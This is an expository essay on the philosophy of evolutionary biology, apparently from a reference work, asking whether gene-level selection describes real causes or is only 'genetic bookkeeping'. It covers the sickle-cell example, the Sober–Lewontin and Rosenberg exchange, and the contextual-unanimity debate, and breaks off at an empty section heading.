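# Genic selection: a cause of evolution or a method of accounting?

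## Genes, fitness and the two claims made for gene-level selection

Genic selection is natural selection at the level of single genes. In Darwin's description of natural selection, organisms differ in how well they survive and reproduce, and the traits of the more successful ones become more common. The genic description applies the same reasoning to variants of a gene, which become more common when they leave more copies than other variants. The American biologist George Williams argued in 1966 that the gene is the real unit on which selection acts, and Richard Dawkins popularized the idea in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). Critics answered that an account based on numbers assigned to genes can be right about the results of selection and still be wrong about its causes.

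### Alleles, genotypes and frequencies

Most animals and many plants carry their chromosomes in pairs, one from each parent. A locus is a place on a chromosome, and alleles are the alternative forms of a gene that can occupy it. If a locus has two alleles, A and a, an organism has one of three genotypes: AA, Aa or aa. Organisms with two copies of the same allele are homozygotes, and those with one of each are heterozygotes. A heterozygote normally puts A into half of its eggs or sperm and a into the other half.

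Suppose that mating is random, so that an organism's genotype is independent of its mate's. Producing an offspring is then like drawing two sex cells at random from a large pool, in which a fraction p carry A and a fraction q = 1 − p carry a. The chance of drawing A twice is p², the chance of drawing one of each is 2pq, since either parent can supply the A, and the chance of drawing a twice is q². These are the proportions of AA, Aa and aa among the offspring. With p = 0.7, they are 49%, 42% and 9%.

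G. H. Hardy and Wilhelm Weinberg each discovered this principle in 1908. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Population Genetics* (2006) explains that one round of random mating produces these proportions from any starting mixture, provided that generations do not overlap. For example, a population with equal numbers of AA and aa organisms and no heterozygotes would have 25% AA, 50% Aa and 25% aa a generation later. If nothing else intervenes, p does not change.

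Selection is one of the things that can intervene, and it does so when genotypes differ in fitness, the expected survival or reproduction (in the mathematical sense) of the organisms that carry them. Sober (2006), in *Conceptual Issues in Evolutionary Biology*, gives the example of an organism with a one-half chance of leaving no offspring, a quarter chance of leaving one, and an eighth each of leaving two or three. Its expected number of offspring is 0.875, although it cannot actually have a fraction of an offspring. Modellers usually set the fitness of the best genotype at 1 and describe any other by its shortfall, the selection coefficient s. If aa organisms survive to breed only 80% as often as the rest, their fitness is 0.8 and s is 0.2.

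Population genetics expresses evolution as change in p, the frequency of an allele, partly because biologists have traditionally used "evolution" to mean any change in a population's genetic composition, though some have criticised that usage. Mutation turns one allele into another, migration brings in alleles from elsewhere, drift changes frequencies at random in a finite population, and selection multiplies some alleles faster than others. All four change p, so a modeller can compare their effects and add them up on the same scale.

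Allele frequencies are also more convenient than genotype frequencies because there are fewer of them to track. Under random mating, the allele frequency p alone determines the proportions of all three genotypes at a locus with two alleles. Ten such loci allow 59,049 genotypes, but ten allele frequencies are enough to calculate their proportions, provided that alleles at different loci combine independently.

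### Williams's argument from the average

Williams wrote *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966) to oppose the habit of explaining traits by their benefit to the group or the species. One example, in the excerpts that Sober reprints, is a herd of deer that outrun bears. The herd loses few members to bears, but only because individual deer escape. If some deer stood guard and others lured the bears away, a biologist would have reason to consider the herd organised. Williams drew from such cases a rule of parsimony that biologists should attribute an adaptation to no higher level than the evidence requires, and should begin by assuming the simplest form of selection, which is selection between alternative alleles.

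Williams chose the gene over the organism as the unit of selection because genes last longer. Socrates may have left many children, but his phenotype (his bodily and behavioural traits) died with him. So did his genotype, because the making of eggs and sperm breaks up every genotype and recombines the pieces. Only the pieces last long enough for selection to accumulate changes in them. Williams cited mutation rates between one in ten thousand and one in ten billion per generation, and selection coefficients in nature many times higher, so selection can spread a gene well before mutation alters it. By 1981, according to Wimsatt's *Units of Selection and the Structure of the Multi-Level Genome*, the dominant view among evolutionary biologists was that larger units are too unstable for selection to act on.

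Permanence shows where the effects of selection can accumulate, but it is weaker evidence about what produces them. A deer's genotype lasts one generation, yet it may still be the reason that deer escaped a bear.

The argument that mattered most in the later dispute is arithmetical. An allele may help in one genetic setting and harm in another, and it may depend on many other genes for having any effect at all. Even so, Williams pointed out, in a given population at a given time it has an "arithmetic mean effect" on reproductive success. At a single locus the averaging is easy to carry out. Under random mating a copy of A has another A as its partner with probability p, and an a with probability q. Writing w for the fitness of a genotype, the averaged gene fitnesses are:

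- for A: p·w(AA) + q·w(Aa)
- for a: p·w(Aa) + q·w(aa)

In the population where aa organisms have fitness 0.8 and the others 1, suppose both alleles start at a frequency of 0.5. The averaged fitness of A is 1, and that of a is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. The mean over both alleles is 0.95, so the new frequency of A is 0.5 × 1/0.95, or about 0.526. Counting organisms gives the same result. Of every hundred born, 25 AA, 50 Aa and 20 aa survive, and 100 of their 190 gene copies are A. The two methods must agree because the gene fitnesses are calculated by averaging the genotype fitnesses for each allele.

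If the frequency of A rises to 0.9, the averaged fitness of a rises from 0.9 to 0.98, although no genotype has become any better at surviving. A copy of a is now paired with A more often, and it does no harm in that pairing.

Williams reasoned further that, because every allele has such a coefficient, one can work out the result for one locus, repeat this for all the others, and so attribute adaptation to selection acting independently at each locus. The average undisputedly exists, but whether selection therefore acts locus by locus is a separate question.

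### Dawkins's rowing crew

Dawkins made the same case with an analogy. A coach has to fill the eight seats of a racing boat and has several candidates for each seat. He races randomly chosen crews against each other, then shuffles the men and races them again. After some weeks he finds that certain men tend to be in the winning boats. The boat stands for a body, each seat for a locus, and the candidates for a seat for rival alleles. A strong rower sometimes loses because he shares a boat with weak ones, just as a good gene sometimes ends up in a body with a lethal one, but over many races such bad luck averages out.

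Dawkins then added a complication. Suppose that some of the men speak only English and others only German, that neither group rows better, and that crews row worse when their members cannot talk to each other. The coach doesn't know this and goes on scoring individuals. If most of the candidates speak English, a German speaker will usually land in a mixed boat and lose, and the coach will mark him down. If most speak German, the same will happen to the English speakers. Either way, the coach ends with a crew that shares one language and seems to have been picked as a unit for its harmony, although he picked the men individually.

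Suppose each boat has two seats, and a pair with a common language wins 60% of its races while a mixed pair wins 40%. In a pool that is 80% English-speaking, an English speaker wins on average 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56% of the time, and a German speaker 44%. If the pool is instead 80% German-speaking, these averages are reversed. In both pools, the coach's tallies are accurate and correctly predict which men he will keep.

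Dawkins used the rowers to argue for parsimony. If scoring single rowers is enough to produce a well-matched crew, nobody needs to suppose that crews are the units of choice, and by the same reasoning nobody needs to suppose that selection picks out whole complexes of genes. This is Williams's parsimony argument again, but it is somewhat weaker when applied to genes. The two hypotheses about the deer predict different observations, since a naturalist could see sentinels and decoys. But a model with one fitness per allele predicts the same frequencies as a model with one fitness per genotype if the allele fitnesses are averages of the genotype fitnesses. Observing those frequencies therefore cannot favour either model, and it is hard to see why using fewer numbers should make a model the truer account of what caused the change.

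### Representation and cause

The case for the gene thus contains two claims. The representation claim is that biologists can always describe the outcome of selection by assigning fitnesses to single alleles. The causal claim is that selection always acts for or against single alleles, so that differences between alleles make some lineages grow and others shrink. Williams's average establishes the representation claim, at least for frequencies from one generation to the next, but it does not by itself establish the causal claim. In the 80% English pool, the coach can correctly assign English speakers a 56% success rate, but rowers win because their partner speaks the same language, not because they speak English.

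Standard definitions of selection do little to distinguish the two claims. The Encyclopedia of Biodiversity (2001) defines selection as differential survival or reproductive success "associated with differences in phenotype or genotype". An association is enough to predict gene frequencies, but not to explain why they changed.

The biologist Ernst Mayr raised two objections to gene-centred thinking in *Animal Species and Evolution* (1963), three years before Williams's book. One was that selection acts directly on phenotypes rather than genes. A bird that hunts moths by sight, for example, takes the ones whose wings stand out against the bark. Williams agreed that selection acts on genes through phenotypes, but denied that this was a problem. A cause can work through intermediate steps. If an allele darkens the wings and dark wings hide the moth, then the allele helps the moth survive. Dawkins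 later distinguished the roles of genes, which are copied, and organisms, which are the vehicles that carry them.

The reply is good but limited. Mayr's objection would in any case count against genotypes as much as against genes, since the bird does not encounter genotypes either. The objection therefore gives no reason to assign fitness values to one rather than the other.

Mayr's other objection was that no gene has a fixed selective value, because the same gene may raise fitness on one genetic background and be nearly lethal on another. Defenders of genic selection replied that an allele's effects, however much they vary from body to body, have a mean, and that this mean determines whether the allele spreads. This reply fully defends the representation claim, but it is a weak defence of the causal claim, because Mayr's point was that the allele makes no steady contribution of its own,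 and a mean can be calculated whether or not the contributions are steady.

William Wimsatt, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, gave this suspicion the name it still has in 1980. *Is there an Empirical Disagreement between Genic and Genotypic Selection Models?* (2014) credits him with first asking whether gene-level descriptions give an accurate causal account of selection or are merely "genetic bookkeeping". A firm's ledger can be entirely correct without explaining why customers stopped coming. In the same way, "bookkeeping" here is a neutral term for tracking and predicting gene frequencies correctly, with no claim about what causes them to change.

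### Three positions

Nearly everyone in the dispute that followed accepted the representation claim. They disagreed about the causal claim and about whether a selection process has only one correct causal description.

Genic monism is the view that the gene-level account is the only correct causal account of every selection process. Williams in 1966 and Dawkins in 1976 come closest to it, though Williams accepted one case in house mice as evidence of selection between groups.

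Hierarchical monism is the view that each selection process has one correct level, or set of levels, which differs from case to case. Elliott Sober and Richard Lewontin argued for it in 1982, using a calculation about sickle-cell anaemia as their main example. Wimsatt, Robert Brandon and Elisabeth Lloyd have defended related views.

Pluralism is the view that at least some selection processes have several correct causal descriptions, at different levels. Dawkins moved towards it in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), where he compared the genic and organismic views to the two ways of seeing a Necker cube, a drawing that seems to flip between two orientations although its lines stay the same. Kim Sterelny and Philip Kitcher (1988), Kenneth Waters (1991), and Benjamin Kerr and Peter Godfrey-Smith (2002) each gave pluralism a different philosophical defence.

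The word "pluralism" has a second, potentially confusing use. Sober calls the biologist David Sloan Wilson's position pluralistic because Wilson holds that some adaptations evolve by selection among genes, some by selection among organisms and some by selection among groups. A hierarchical monist can agree with all of that, but denies that the same process could be described with equal truth as selection among genes and as selection among organisms.

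## Sober and Lewontin's charge that gene fitnesses are artifacts

Sickle-cell anaemia is the textbook example of heterozygote superiority, in which organisms with two different alleles at a locus are fitter than those with two copies of either. The S allele alters haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. People with two copies of S have severe anaemia, and most die young without treatment. People with one S and one copy of the ordinary allele, A, are usually healthy and survive malaria better than people with two copies of A. AS is therefore the fittest of the three genotypes where malaria is common.

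In *Artifact, Cause and Genic Selection* (1982), the philosopher Sober and the population geneticist Lewontin based their case against genic monism on heterozygote superiority. They accepted the representation claim but objected that Williams and Dawkins had mistaken the product of a calculation for a cause in nature, an error philosophers call reification. In cases like sickle-cell anaemia, they argued, the fitness of a gene is an artifact of the fitnesses of genotypes.

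### The sickle-cell calculation

Let p be the frequency of A and q the frequency of S. Weighting each genotype fitness by how often the partner allele occurs, as before, gives the averaged gene fitnesses:

- w_A = p·w_AA + q·w_AS
- w_S = q·w_SS + p·w_AS

Suppose the genotype fitnesses are 0.9 for AA, 1 for AS and 0.2 for SS. (These are round figures for illustration, and real values vary with the amount of malaria and the quality of medical care.) When S is rare, at a frequency of 0.05, w_A is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.905 and w_S is 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.96, so S is fitter and spreads. When S is common, it nearly always does worse than A, because more of its copies end up in SS children.

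| Frequency of S | w_A | w_S | Frequency of S a generation later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.905 | 0.960 | 0.053 |
| 0.111 | 0.911 | 0.911 | 0.111 |
| 0.20 | 0.920 | 0.840 | 0.186 |

The frequency of S stops changing when the two gene fitnesses are equal. Setting 0.9p + q equal to 0.2q + p gives 0.8q = 0.1p, so q = 1/9, or about 0.111. Selection moves the frequency of S towards that value from either side and holds it there. Nobody in the dispute questions these figures.

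### Selection at equilibrium

When the frequency of S is 0.111, children still die because of their genotypes, but the gene fitnesses are equal. A modeller who takes those fitnesses at face value will therefore conclude that selection has stopped. Of 10,000 newborns, about 7,901 are AA, 1,975 are AS and 123 are SS. About 790 of the AA children and 99 of the SS children die before they can breed, which is nearly 9% of the generation. Those deaths remove about 1,580 copies of A and 198 copies of S. This is the same eight-to-one ratio as that of A to S in the population, so the frequencies do not change.

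Sober and Lewontin made the point with a more extreme case, in which both homozygotes always die before breeding. AA and aa have a fitness of 0, and Aa has a fitness of 1, so all the adults are heterozygotes. Their offspring are one quarter AA, one half Aa and one quarter aa, and after selection the proportions are 0, 1 and 0. The population swings between these two compositions in every generation, and half of all newborns die each time. The frequency of A is 0.5 among both newborns and adults. Both gene fitnesses are 0.5, so the selection coefficient is zero. It would be a mistake to read that zero as the absence of selection, because selection in this case is about as strong as it can be.

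A fitness of 0.5 does show that half of the copies perish, as a defender of the gene-level model could answer, but it doesn't show why. A flood that drowned half the newborns at random would give the same two numbers as the lethal homozygotes, even though survival depends entirely on genotype in the case of the homozygotes and not at all in the flood.

Sober and Lewontin compared gene fitnesses with net forces in physics. A book on a table stays still because gravity pulls it down and the table pushes it up equally hard. The net force is zero, which is enough to predict that the book will not move. But the net force is also zero on a book drifting in empty space with nothing acting on it. To explain why the book on the table stays still, a physicist has to mention gravity and the table. In the sickle-cell case, malaria removes copies of A and anaemia removes copies of S, and equal gene fitnesses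 show only that these losses balance.

The comparison works well for equilibrium, though philosophers also disagree about forces. Nancy Cartwright, whom Sober and Lewontin cite, argued in 1980 that only the net force is real and that its components are just part of the physicist's calculation. Deaths from malaria and deaths from anaemia avoid this difficulty because they are separate events that a doctor can count. The comparison is weaker away from equilibrium, where the net force is not zero and determines how the book accelerates. Someone who thinks of gene fitnesses as net forces might therefore reasonably count them as causes.

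### Numbers that change while the biology stays the same

As S spreads from a frequency of 0.05 to 0.111, its averaged fitness falls from 0.96 to 0.911. Meanwhile, AS children remain as resistant to malaria as before, SS children get no sicker, and the fitnesses of AA, AS and SS stay at 0.9, 1 and 0.2. Sober and Lewontin took this as a sign that the genotype fitnesses describe the causes, and they dismissed genic selection coefficients as "gerrymandered hodgepodges" of genotype fitnesses and gene frequencies.

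They drew a parallel with "grue", a word that the American philosopher Nelson Goodman invented for a puzzle about induction. In one version, something is grue before a certain date if it is green, and grue from that date on if it is blue. An emerald that stays green stops being grue on that date, although the emerald itself has not changed. Sober and Lewontin argued that, in the same way, a drop in the fitness of S need not reflect any change in how the allele affects the people who carry it.

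But the parallel is imperfect. When an emerald stops being grue, only the date has changed. When the fitness of S falls, copies of S have become more likely to share a body with another S, and more of them die. This is a change in the population, even if it isn't a change in what any genotype does. Later defenders of genic selection built on this difference by treating the partner allele as part of a gene's environment. Ecologists are used to fitnesses that depend on how common a type is. For example, a predator that learns to look for the most common kind of moth gives rare kinds an advantage, and nobody calls that advantage an artifact even though it shrinks as the rare kinds multiply.

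The genotype fitnesses are also constant partly because of the example chosen. If people drained the swamps and malaria disappeared, the fitness of AA would rise relative to that of AS, although human biology had not changed. But the genotype fitnesses do not change *merely because S has become more common*. This stability is useful for explaining the spread of S, since one can state the genotype fitnesses once and then work out every later generation from them.

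### From genotypes to genes and back

Goodman pointed out that definitions do not show which vocabulary is more basic. English speakers can define "grue" as green before a certain date and blue afterwards. People who had grown up with "grue" and its opposite "bleen" (blue before the date, green afterwards) could define "green" as grue before the date and bleen afterwards. Gene and genotype fitnesses usually can't be translated in both directions like this. Anyone who knows the genotype fitnesses and the gene frequencies can calculate the gene fitnesses, but usually can't work back from the gene fitnesses to the genotype fitnesses.

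The sickle-cell figures show why. Suppose a biologist knows that S has a frequency of 0.05, that w_A is 0.905 and that w_S is 0.96. This gives two equations for three unknown genotype fitnesses, and many combinations satisfy them. One is the familiar 0.9 for AA, 1 for AS and 0.2 for SS. Another is roughly 0.903 for AA, 0.95 for AS and 1.15 for SS. In the second population S causes no disease, since two copies are better than one. Both populations have the same gene fitnesses now, but S will eventually replace A only in the second.

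Sober and Lewontin conceded in a footnote that a locus with two alleles can be an exception. Modellers usually express fitnesses relative to one genotype, and if they fix the heterozygote at 1, only two unknowns remain. The fitness of AA must then be (0.905 − 0.05)/0.95 = 0.9, and that of SS must be (0.96 − 0.95)/0.05 = 0.2. This no longer works with three alleles, which form six genotypes, because fixing one fitness leaves five unknowns and there are only three gene fitnesses to calculate them from. Ten alleles form 55 genotypes, which leaves 54 unknowns and only ten gene fitnesses.

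The later paper *Is there an Empirical Disagreement between Genic and Genotypic Selection Models?* summarizes this part of the charge as the complaint that the genic model leaves out crucial information because it is derived from the genotypic one. The complaint is correct for a single pair of averages at a single frequency, but it does not by itself show that gene fitnesses are not causes. The temperature of a gas can be derived from the motions of its molecules, and the individual motions cannot be derived from the temperature, yet most people would agree that raising the temperature makes a balloon expand. A quantity that is derived in this one-way fashion contains less information than the quantities it comes from, but it can still be a cause.

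### Selection of S and selection for S

The most philosophical part of the charge concerns selection for a property, which means that having the property causes success. Sober's book *The Nature of Selection* (1984) explains the idea with a children's toy that contains marbles of different sizes, with holes that only the small ones fit through. All the small marbles happen to be green, so green marbles collect at the bottom. This is selection *of* green marbles but selection *for* being small, because their size got them through the holes.

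In those terms, there is selection of S whenever S becomes more common. Whether there is selection for S depends on what having it does, and that depends on its partner. If the partner is A, replacing another A with an S raises a child's fitness from 0.9 to 1, a gain of 0.1. If the partner is S, the same replacement lowers fitness from 1 to 0.2, a loss of 0.8. The difference between the averaged gene fitnesses is just these two effects weighted by how often each partner occurs:

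w_S − w_A = p × 0.1 − q × 0.8

At a frequency of 0.05, the average effect of S is 0.095 − 0.04 = 0.055, and S spreads. At 0.111 it is zero. At 0.20 it is 0.08 − 0.16 = −0.08, and S declines. For Sober and Lewontin, the two effects, +0.1 and −0.8, are the causal facts here, and the average only summarises how the population happens to divide between them. Selection favours having one allele of each kind, and S has no single effect for it to favour.

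In *Heritability and The Units of Selection*, a Cambridge dissertation defending genic selection, López Beltrán (1987) objected that the comparison with marbles is misleading. Greenness plays no part in getting a marble through a hole, and the correlation between colour and size comes only from how someone stocked the toy. An allele, however, is correlated with a trait because it helps to produce it. In the sickle-cell case, S alters the haemoglobin and the altered haemoglobin hinders the malaria parasite, so the child survives.

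He is right that S has causal effects, and Sober would not deny it. In his book, Sober distinguishes claims about single individuals from claims about a whole population. It can be true that one child survived malaria because of an S allele and that another died because of one. Sober denied that such truths can be combined into a statement about what S does in the population in general. For that, he held, an allele must raise fitness in at least one causally relevant context and lower it in none. S fails this uniform-effect requirement.

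Much of the argument depends on that requirement. Without it, a defender of genic selection could make the ordinary causal claim that S promotes survival in some settings, harms it in others, and on balance promotes it while S is rare. Waters (1991), in *Tempered Realism about the Force of Selection*, rejects the requirement as false. The argument from equilibrium does not need the requirement, because at equilibrium the deaths continue and the gene coefficients are zero on any view of causation.

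### Mates and other loci

The reasoning that favours the genotype over the gene can also favour the mating pair over the genotype. Sober and Lewontin also considered fertility, which can depend on how the genotypes of two mates combine. In an invented example, a female leaves four offspring with a male of her own genotype and two with any other male. If her genotype makes up 80% of the males, females like her average 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.6 offspring. If it makes up 20%, they average 2.4. The genotype's fertility changes with its frequency, just as the fitness of S did, and only the fertility of each type of mating pair stays fixed. Dawkins's English- and German-speaking rowers are a similar case.

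An allele's fitness can also depend on alleles at other loci. Lewontin had studied an example with M. J. D. White in *Moraba scura*, an Australian grasshopper. Two of its chromosomes each come in two forms that differ by an inversion, a stretch of chromosome that runs in the opposite direction. The genes in such a stretch are mostly inherited together, so the two forms behave much like two alleles. A grasshopper can have any of three genotypes for each chromosome, which makes nine combinations. Each combination has its own fitness, and the effect of a genotype for one chromosome depends on the genotype for the other.

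This would not matter if the fitnesses multiplied. Suppose that one genotype cuts an insect's survival to 80% of what it would have been, and that a genotype on another chromosome cuts it to 50%. If insects with both survive 40% as well as those with neither, each genotype has the same proportional effect with or without the other, and a biologist can study the chromosomes separately. But if insects with both survive 90% as well, the first genotype, which reduces survival by a fifth on its own, almost doubles it when the second is present, from 50% to 90%. Lewontin had argued in 1974 that biologists can treat two loci independently only if their fitnesses multiply. Otherwise, he thought, they have to start with the whole combination and work down to the single locus, because they cannot build the combination up from its parts.

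The nine fitness values for *Moraba scura* can still be averaged into three for each chromosome, and those three into two, one for each form of the chromosome. But Sober and Lewontin pointed out that even the values for genotypes on one chromosome are then artifacts of the nine combinations. Their objection to gene fitnesses therefore also applies to genotype fitnesses whenever the genotype covers only part of what affects fitness.

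This strengthens the charge in one way, because it shows that Sober and Lewontin were not simply favoring genotypes. But it also makes the charge harder to limit. Few loci have effects that are wholly independent of the rest of the genome. If every fitness averaged over relevant differences were an artifact, almost every fitness biologists have measured would be one, including that of the AS genotype, whose carriers differ at thousands of other loci. Sober and Lewontin therefore need a way to distinguish harmless averages from misleading ones. The uniform-effect requirement is one way, because if an effect has the same direction in every context, the average at least has that direction too.

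The extra cases show how little it takes to assign a fitness to a gene. In his 1984 book Sober called averaging over contexts the "magic wand" of genic selectionism, because it works on every selection process regardless of its causal structure. This is awkward for Williams in particular. Suppose that an allele spreads only because groups in which it is common last longer than others. It still has an arithmetic mean effect on reproductive success, and therefore a selection coefficient. If having a coefficient were enough to make selection genic, then group selection would be genic too, and Williams would have had no need to look for evidence of it. But he treated group selection as a real possibility for which the evidence was poor, so he must have meant more by selection between alleles than that alleles have average effects.

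### Suppressors and the mouse t-allele

One could easily reduce all this to the simple rule that selection acts at a higher level whenever a gene's fitness depends on its context. Wimsatt came close to such a rule. López Beltrán quotes his definition of a unit of selection as an entity with heritable, context-independent differences in fitness, where no smaller entity has the same differences. By that standard, a gene whose effect varies with the other genes present would seem not to be a unit of selection.

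Sober and Lewontin used the example of a suppressor, a gene that switches off the effect of another, to show that dependence on context is not enough to make a gene's fitness an artifact. Suppose an allele raises survival by 10%, except in organisms with a suppressor at a different locus, where it does nothing. Its average benefit is 10% if no organism has the suppressor and 5% if half do, and it shrinks towards zero as the suppressor spreads further. The allele's average fitness therefore depends on genetic context and changes with the frequency of another gene. Even so, it would be odd to say that selection favours only combinations of the two, because the allele by itself provides the same benefit wherever it has any effect, and the suppressor only determines how many organisms benefit.

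The allele with a suppressor helps or does nothing, whereas S helps some individuals and harms others. An average effect of 5% is therefore a fair, if rough, description of what the first allele does, but an average of zero doesn't describe S's effect on any individual. So the fact that gene fitnesses vary with frequency is not enough by itself to support the charge, because they also vary when a suppressor spreads.

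Some selection acts on genes even by a strict test. Sober and Lewontin's example was meiotic drive in the house mouse, in which males with one copy of the t-allele pass it to far more than half of their sperm. The t-allele and the alternative allele are in the same male, so the reason one leaves more copies must be a difference between the alleles, not between organisms. Saying that selection favours t over the alternative therefore gives the cause of the change as well as the amount.

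Selection also acts against t at the level of organisms, because many forms of the t-allele make males with two copies sterile. In 1960 Lewontin and his colleague L. C. Dunn added a third process to explain why t was rarer in wild mice than drive and sterility together predicted. Mice breed in small local groups, and a group may by chance end up with only sterile males and die out, which removes its copies of t. Williams accepted this case as evidence of selection between groups. One could combine all three processes into a single fitness for t, and with the right numbers it would give the right frequency. But it would not show that one process favours t and two oppose it, which a biologist would want to know before predicting what happens if, for instance, the mice begin to live in larger groups.

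Sober and Lewontin also cite two articles from 1980 on "selfish DNA", stretches of DNA that spread by copying themselves within the genome. If such a sequence has no effect on the organism, its multiplication may be another case of selection at the level of the gene. Sober and Lewontin therefore deny only that genes are always units of selection.

### Rosenberg's objection

The philosopher Alexander Rosenberg replied within a year in *Coefficients, effects, and genic selection* (1983). He accused Sober and Lewontin of confusing genic selectionism, a theory about what causes evolution, with population genetics, a convenient mathematical model for it. In his view, the strange behavior of the model's coefficients did not show that the theory is false. He added that selection coefficients, whether for genes or genotypes, don't cause anything. They are effects of differences in fitness, and they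 measure how much better some types do, much as a growth rate measures how fast a savings account has grown without making it grow.

Rosenberg has a strong point about coefficients, and it weakens one part of the charge. If no coefficient is a cause, then genotype coefficients are not causes either, even if they are steady. One would have to look for causes among physical events involving parasites, blood cells and deaths. But Sober and Lewontin can accept this and restate their case without coefficients. A child with one S allele survives malaria better than a child with none, and a child with two is worse off than either. The combination of alleles determines which of these happens, whether or not anyone calculates a fitness.

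Rosenberg also disputed the example with lethal homozygotes. He observed that the proportions of genes and of genotypes stay the same from one generation to the next, so it seems equally reasonable to deny that any selection takes place. The proportions of genotypes do change *within* each generation, but he thought that this was arguably not selection.

This is his weakest argument. Biologists ordinarily separate selection from the response to selection. A farmer who breeds only from the heaviest cattle is selecting them, even if their extra weight came entirely from better feed and their calves are no heavier than the previous generation. Likewise, when half the newborns in every generation die because of their alleles, it is natural to call that selection without lasting change. López Beltrán, who otherwise sides with Rosenberg, makes the same correction and suggests that the example lacks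 evolution rather than selection.

In *Reply to Rosenberg on Genic Selectionism* (1983), Sober and Lewontin answered that Rosenberg had "matters precisely backwards". They had argued that Williams and Dawkins were the ones who confused a model with a causal theory. The main point of their original paper, they wrote, was that being able to represent evolution by selection coefficients attached to single genes does not imply that selection is always for or against having those single genes.

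The sickle-cell case refutes the argument from averages. Williams inferred from the existence of an average effect that selection acts at each locus separately, and the case shows that this does not follow. But Rosenberg's distinction between theory and model implies that genic selectionists might have another argument for the causal claim that does not rely on averages.

López Beltrán tried to base one on heritability, the tendency of offspring to resemble their parents because of the genes they inherit. Selection among organisms can change later generations only if the favoured trait reappears in the offspring, and it reappears because certain alleles help to cause it. Differences between alleles must therefore be among the causes wherever selection produces evolution. López Beltrán concluded that genes are not an alternative to organisms or groups as the unit of selection, because they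 play a different role. Organisms or groups interact with the world and succeed or fail, and genes make success heritable. This is close to Dawkins's distinction between replicators (genes) and their vehicles.

The argument shows that alleles matter causally in any evolution by natural selection, which neither Sober nor Lewontin had disputed, but it doesn't show that selection is for single alleles. In a population where the frequency of S has risen from 0.05 to 0.053, it rose because AS children outlived AA children and passed S to about half of their own children. Inheritance of a single allele explains how S was passed on, but the survival advantage depended on having one allele of each kind. López Beltrán himself allows that at equilibrium the correlation between having an allele and surviving disappears, so selection among organisms continues without selection among replicators, which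 is very nearly how Sober and Lewontin describe the same population.

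## Whether a cause must have the same effect in every context

An allele such as S helps some children and harms others. Whether it can cause its own spread depends partly on what a cause is. In *The Nature of Selection*, Sober took his account of causation from probabilistic theories, which philosophers had developed to deal with causes that do not always produce their effects. For example, most smokers never get lung cancer, but smoking makes it more likely.

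### The requirement and its source

On these theories a cause raises the probability of its effect, but many things do that without being causes. *The Red Herring of Probability Raising* (Weinberger 2025) gives the example of a strong Belgian beer that makes drinkers happy at first and gives them headaches the next day. Happy drinkers are more likely to wake up with headaches, but happiness doesn't cause the headaches, and the correlation disappears among people who have drunk the same amount.

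Nancy Cartwright proposed in 1979 that a genuine cause must raise the probability of its effect in every context, where each context holds fixed all the other causes of the effect except those that the suspected cause itself brings about. A year later Brian Skyrms suggested a weaker rule, that a cause must raise the probability in some contexts and lower it in none. Sober set out both versions in *Causal Factors, Causal Inference, Causal Explanation*, a symposium with David Papineau. Under the first, smoking causes heart attacks among American adults only if it raises every individual's chance of one, while under the second it must raise at least one individual's chance and lower nobody's.

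The weaker version is the uniform-effect requirement. In symbols, C is a positive cause of E in a population if, for every causally relevant context B that occurs there,

P(E | C and B) ≥ P(E | not-C and B),

and the left side is strictly greater for at least one B. Philosophers usually call this principle contextual unanimity. Waters calls it a "Pareto-style" requirement, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who counted a change as an improvement if it made somebody better off and nobody worse off.

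In the case of selection, the cause C is having a certain trait or allele, and the effect E is surviving or reproducing. The artifact charge relies on the requirement that a cause have the same effect in every context. Because S has opposite effects in different contexts, the requirement implies that there is no selection for S, even while S is spreading.

### Dark moths in a patchy wood

Sterelny and Kitcher argued against the requirement in 1988 with a version of the peppered moth story. Soot blackened the trees of industrial England in the nineteenth century, and a dark form of the moth, which birds could not easily see against the soot, largely replaced the pale form. In Sterelny and Kitcher's version, a polluted wood still has some clean patches, where the dark moths are easier to see than the pale ones. If dark moths do better in the wood as a whole, biologists will say that selection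 there favours dark colouring. The requirement implies that they are wrong, because dark colouring lowers a moth's chances of survival in the clean patches.

In a hypothetical example, moths of both colours land on sooty trees 80% of the time and on clean ones 20% of the time.

| | Sooty trees | Clean trees | Whole wood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark moths | 60% | 30% | 54% |
| Pale moths | 40% | 60% | 44% |
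| Effect of being dark | +20 points | −30 points | +10 points |

A defender of the requirement can divide the wood into two contexts and say that selection favours dark moths on sooty trees and pale moths on clean ones. This division helps a biologist predict, for example, that dark moths will lose their advantage once 40% of landings are on clean trees. But sooty trees also differ from one another. Some have pale lichen on their upper branches, and some stand near the nests of birds that hunt from below. If any such difference reverses the effect of colour for a few moths, the defender must divide the contexts further.

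The splitting may end only with single organisms, leaving a biologist with a list of moths and what happened to each, but no general statement about selection. Sterelny and Kitcher thought that evolutionary theory "has no use for such a fine grain of description" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fitness). They wrote that the theory aims to make clear the central tendencies of evolving populations.

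The philosopher John Dupré (1990) gave a numerical argument for the same conclusion in *Probabilistic Causality*. If n yes-or-no factors affect an outcome, they form 2ⁿ combinations, and the requirement must hold in each. Dupré observed that with about thirty factors, there would be roughly as many combinations as human beings (thirty-three factors give 8.6 billion). Each combination would then apply to about one person on average, and many would apply to nobody.

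One could ignore the empty contexts, but Dupré thought this led to paradox, since the birth of one baby with an unusual constitution could make it false that smoking causes lung cancer. The S allele is a similar case. While S is so rare that every copy is paired with an A, it meets the requirement, and there is selection for it. When the first SS child is born, selection for S stops throughout the population, although nothing has changed for the AS children who survive malaria.

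Dupré also found it arbitrary to give a reversed effect special treatment. The requirement allows a suppressor to reduce an allele's benefit from 10% to nothing, but not to turn it into a loss of 1%. He argued that anyone who wants causes to behave uniformly should ask for the same strength of effect in every context as well as the same direction. The direction matters to someone deciding whether to take a drug, because a weak drug only wastes money while a harmful one may kill, but it is harder to see why it should matter to whether the drug has an effect.

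The moths are a good counterexample to the requirement, but they differ from S in a way that supports Sober. Dark moths don't make trees cleaner by becoming more common, so the average effect of dark colouring stays at +10 points as they spread, unless something else changes the wood. The spread of S, however, produces the context in which S is harmful. A biologist who knows only the average effect of colour can predict many generations of moths, but the average effect of S must be recalculated each generation. This is a reason to prefer the genotype fitnesses in an explanation, but it doesn't show that the average effect of S is not causal.

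### The exchange of 1990 and Waters's two assumptions

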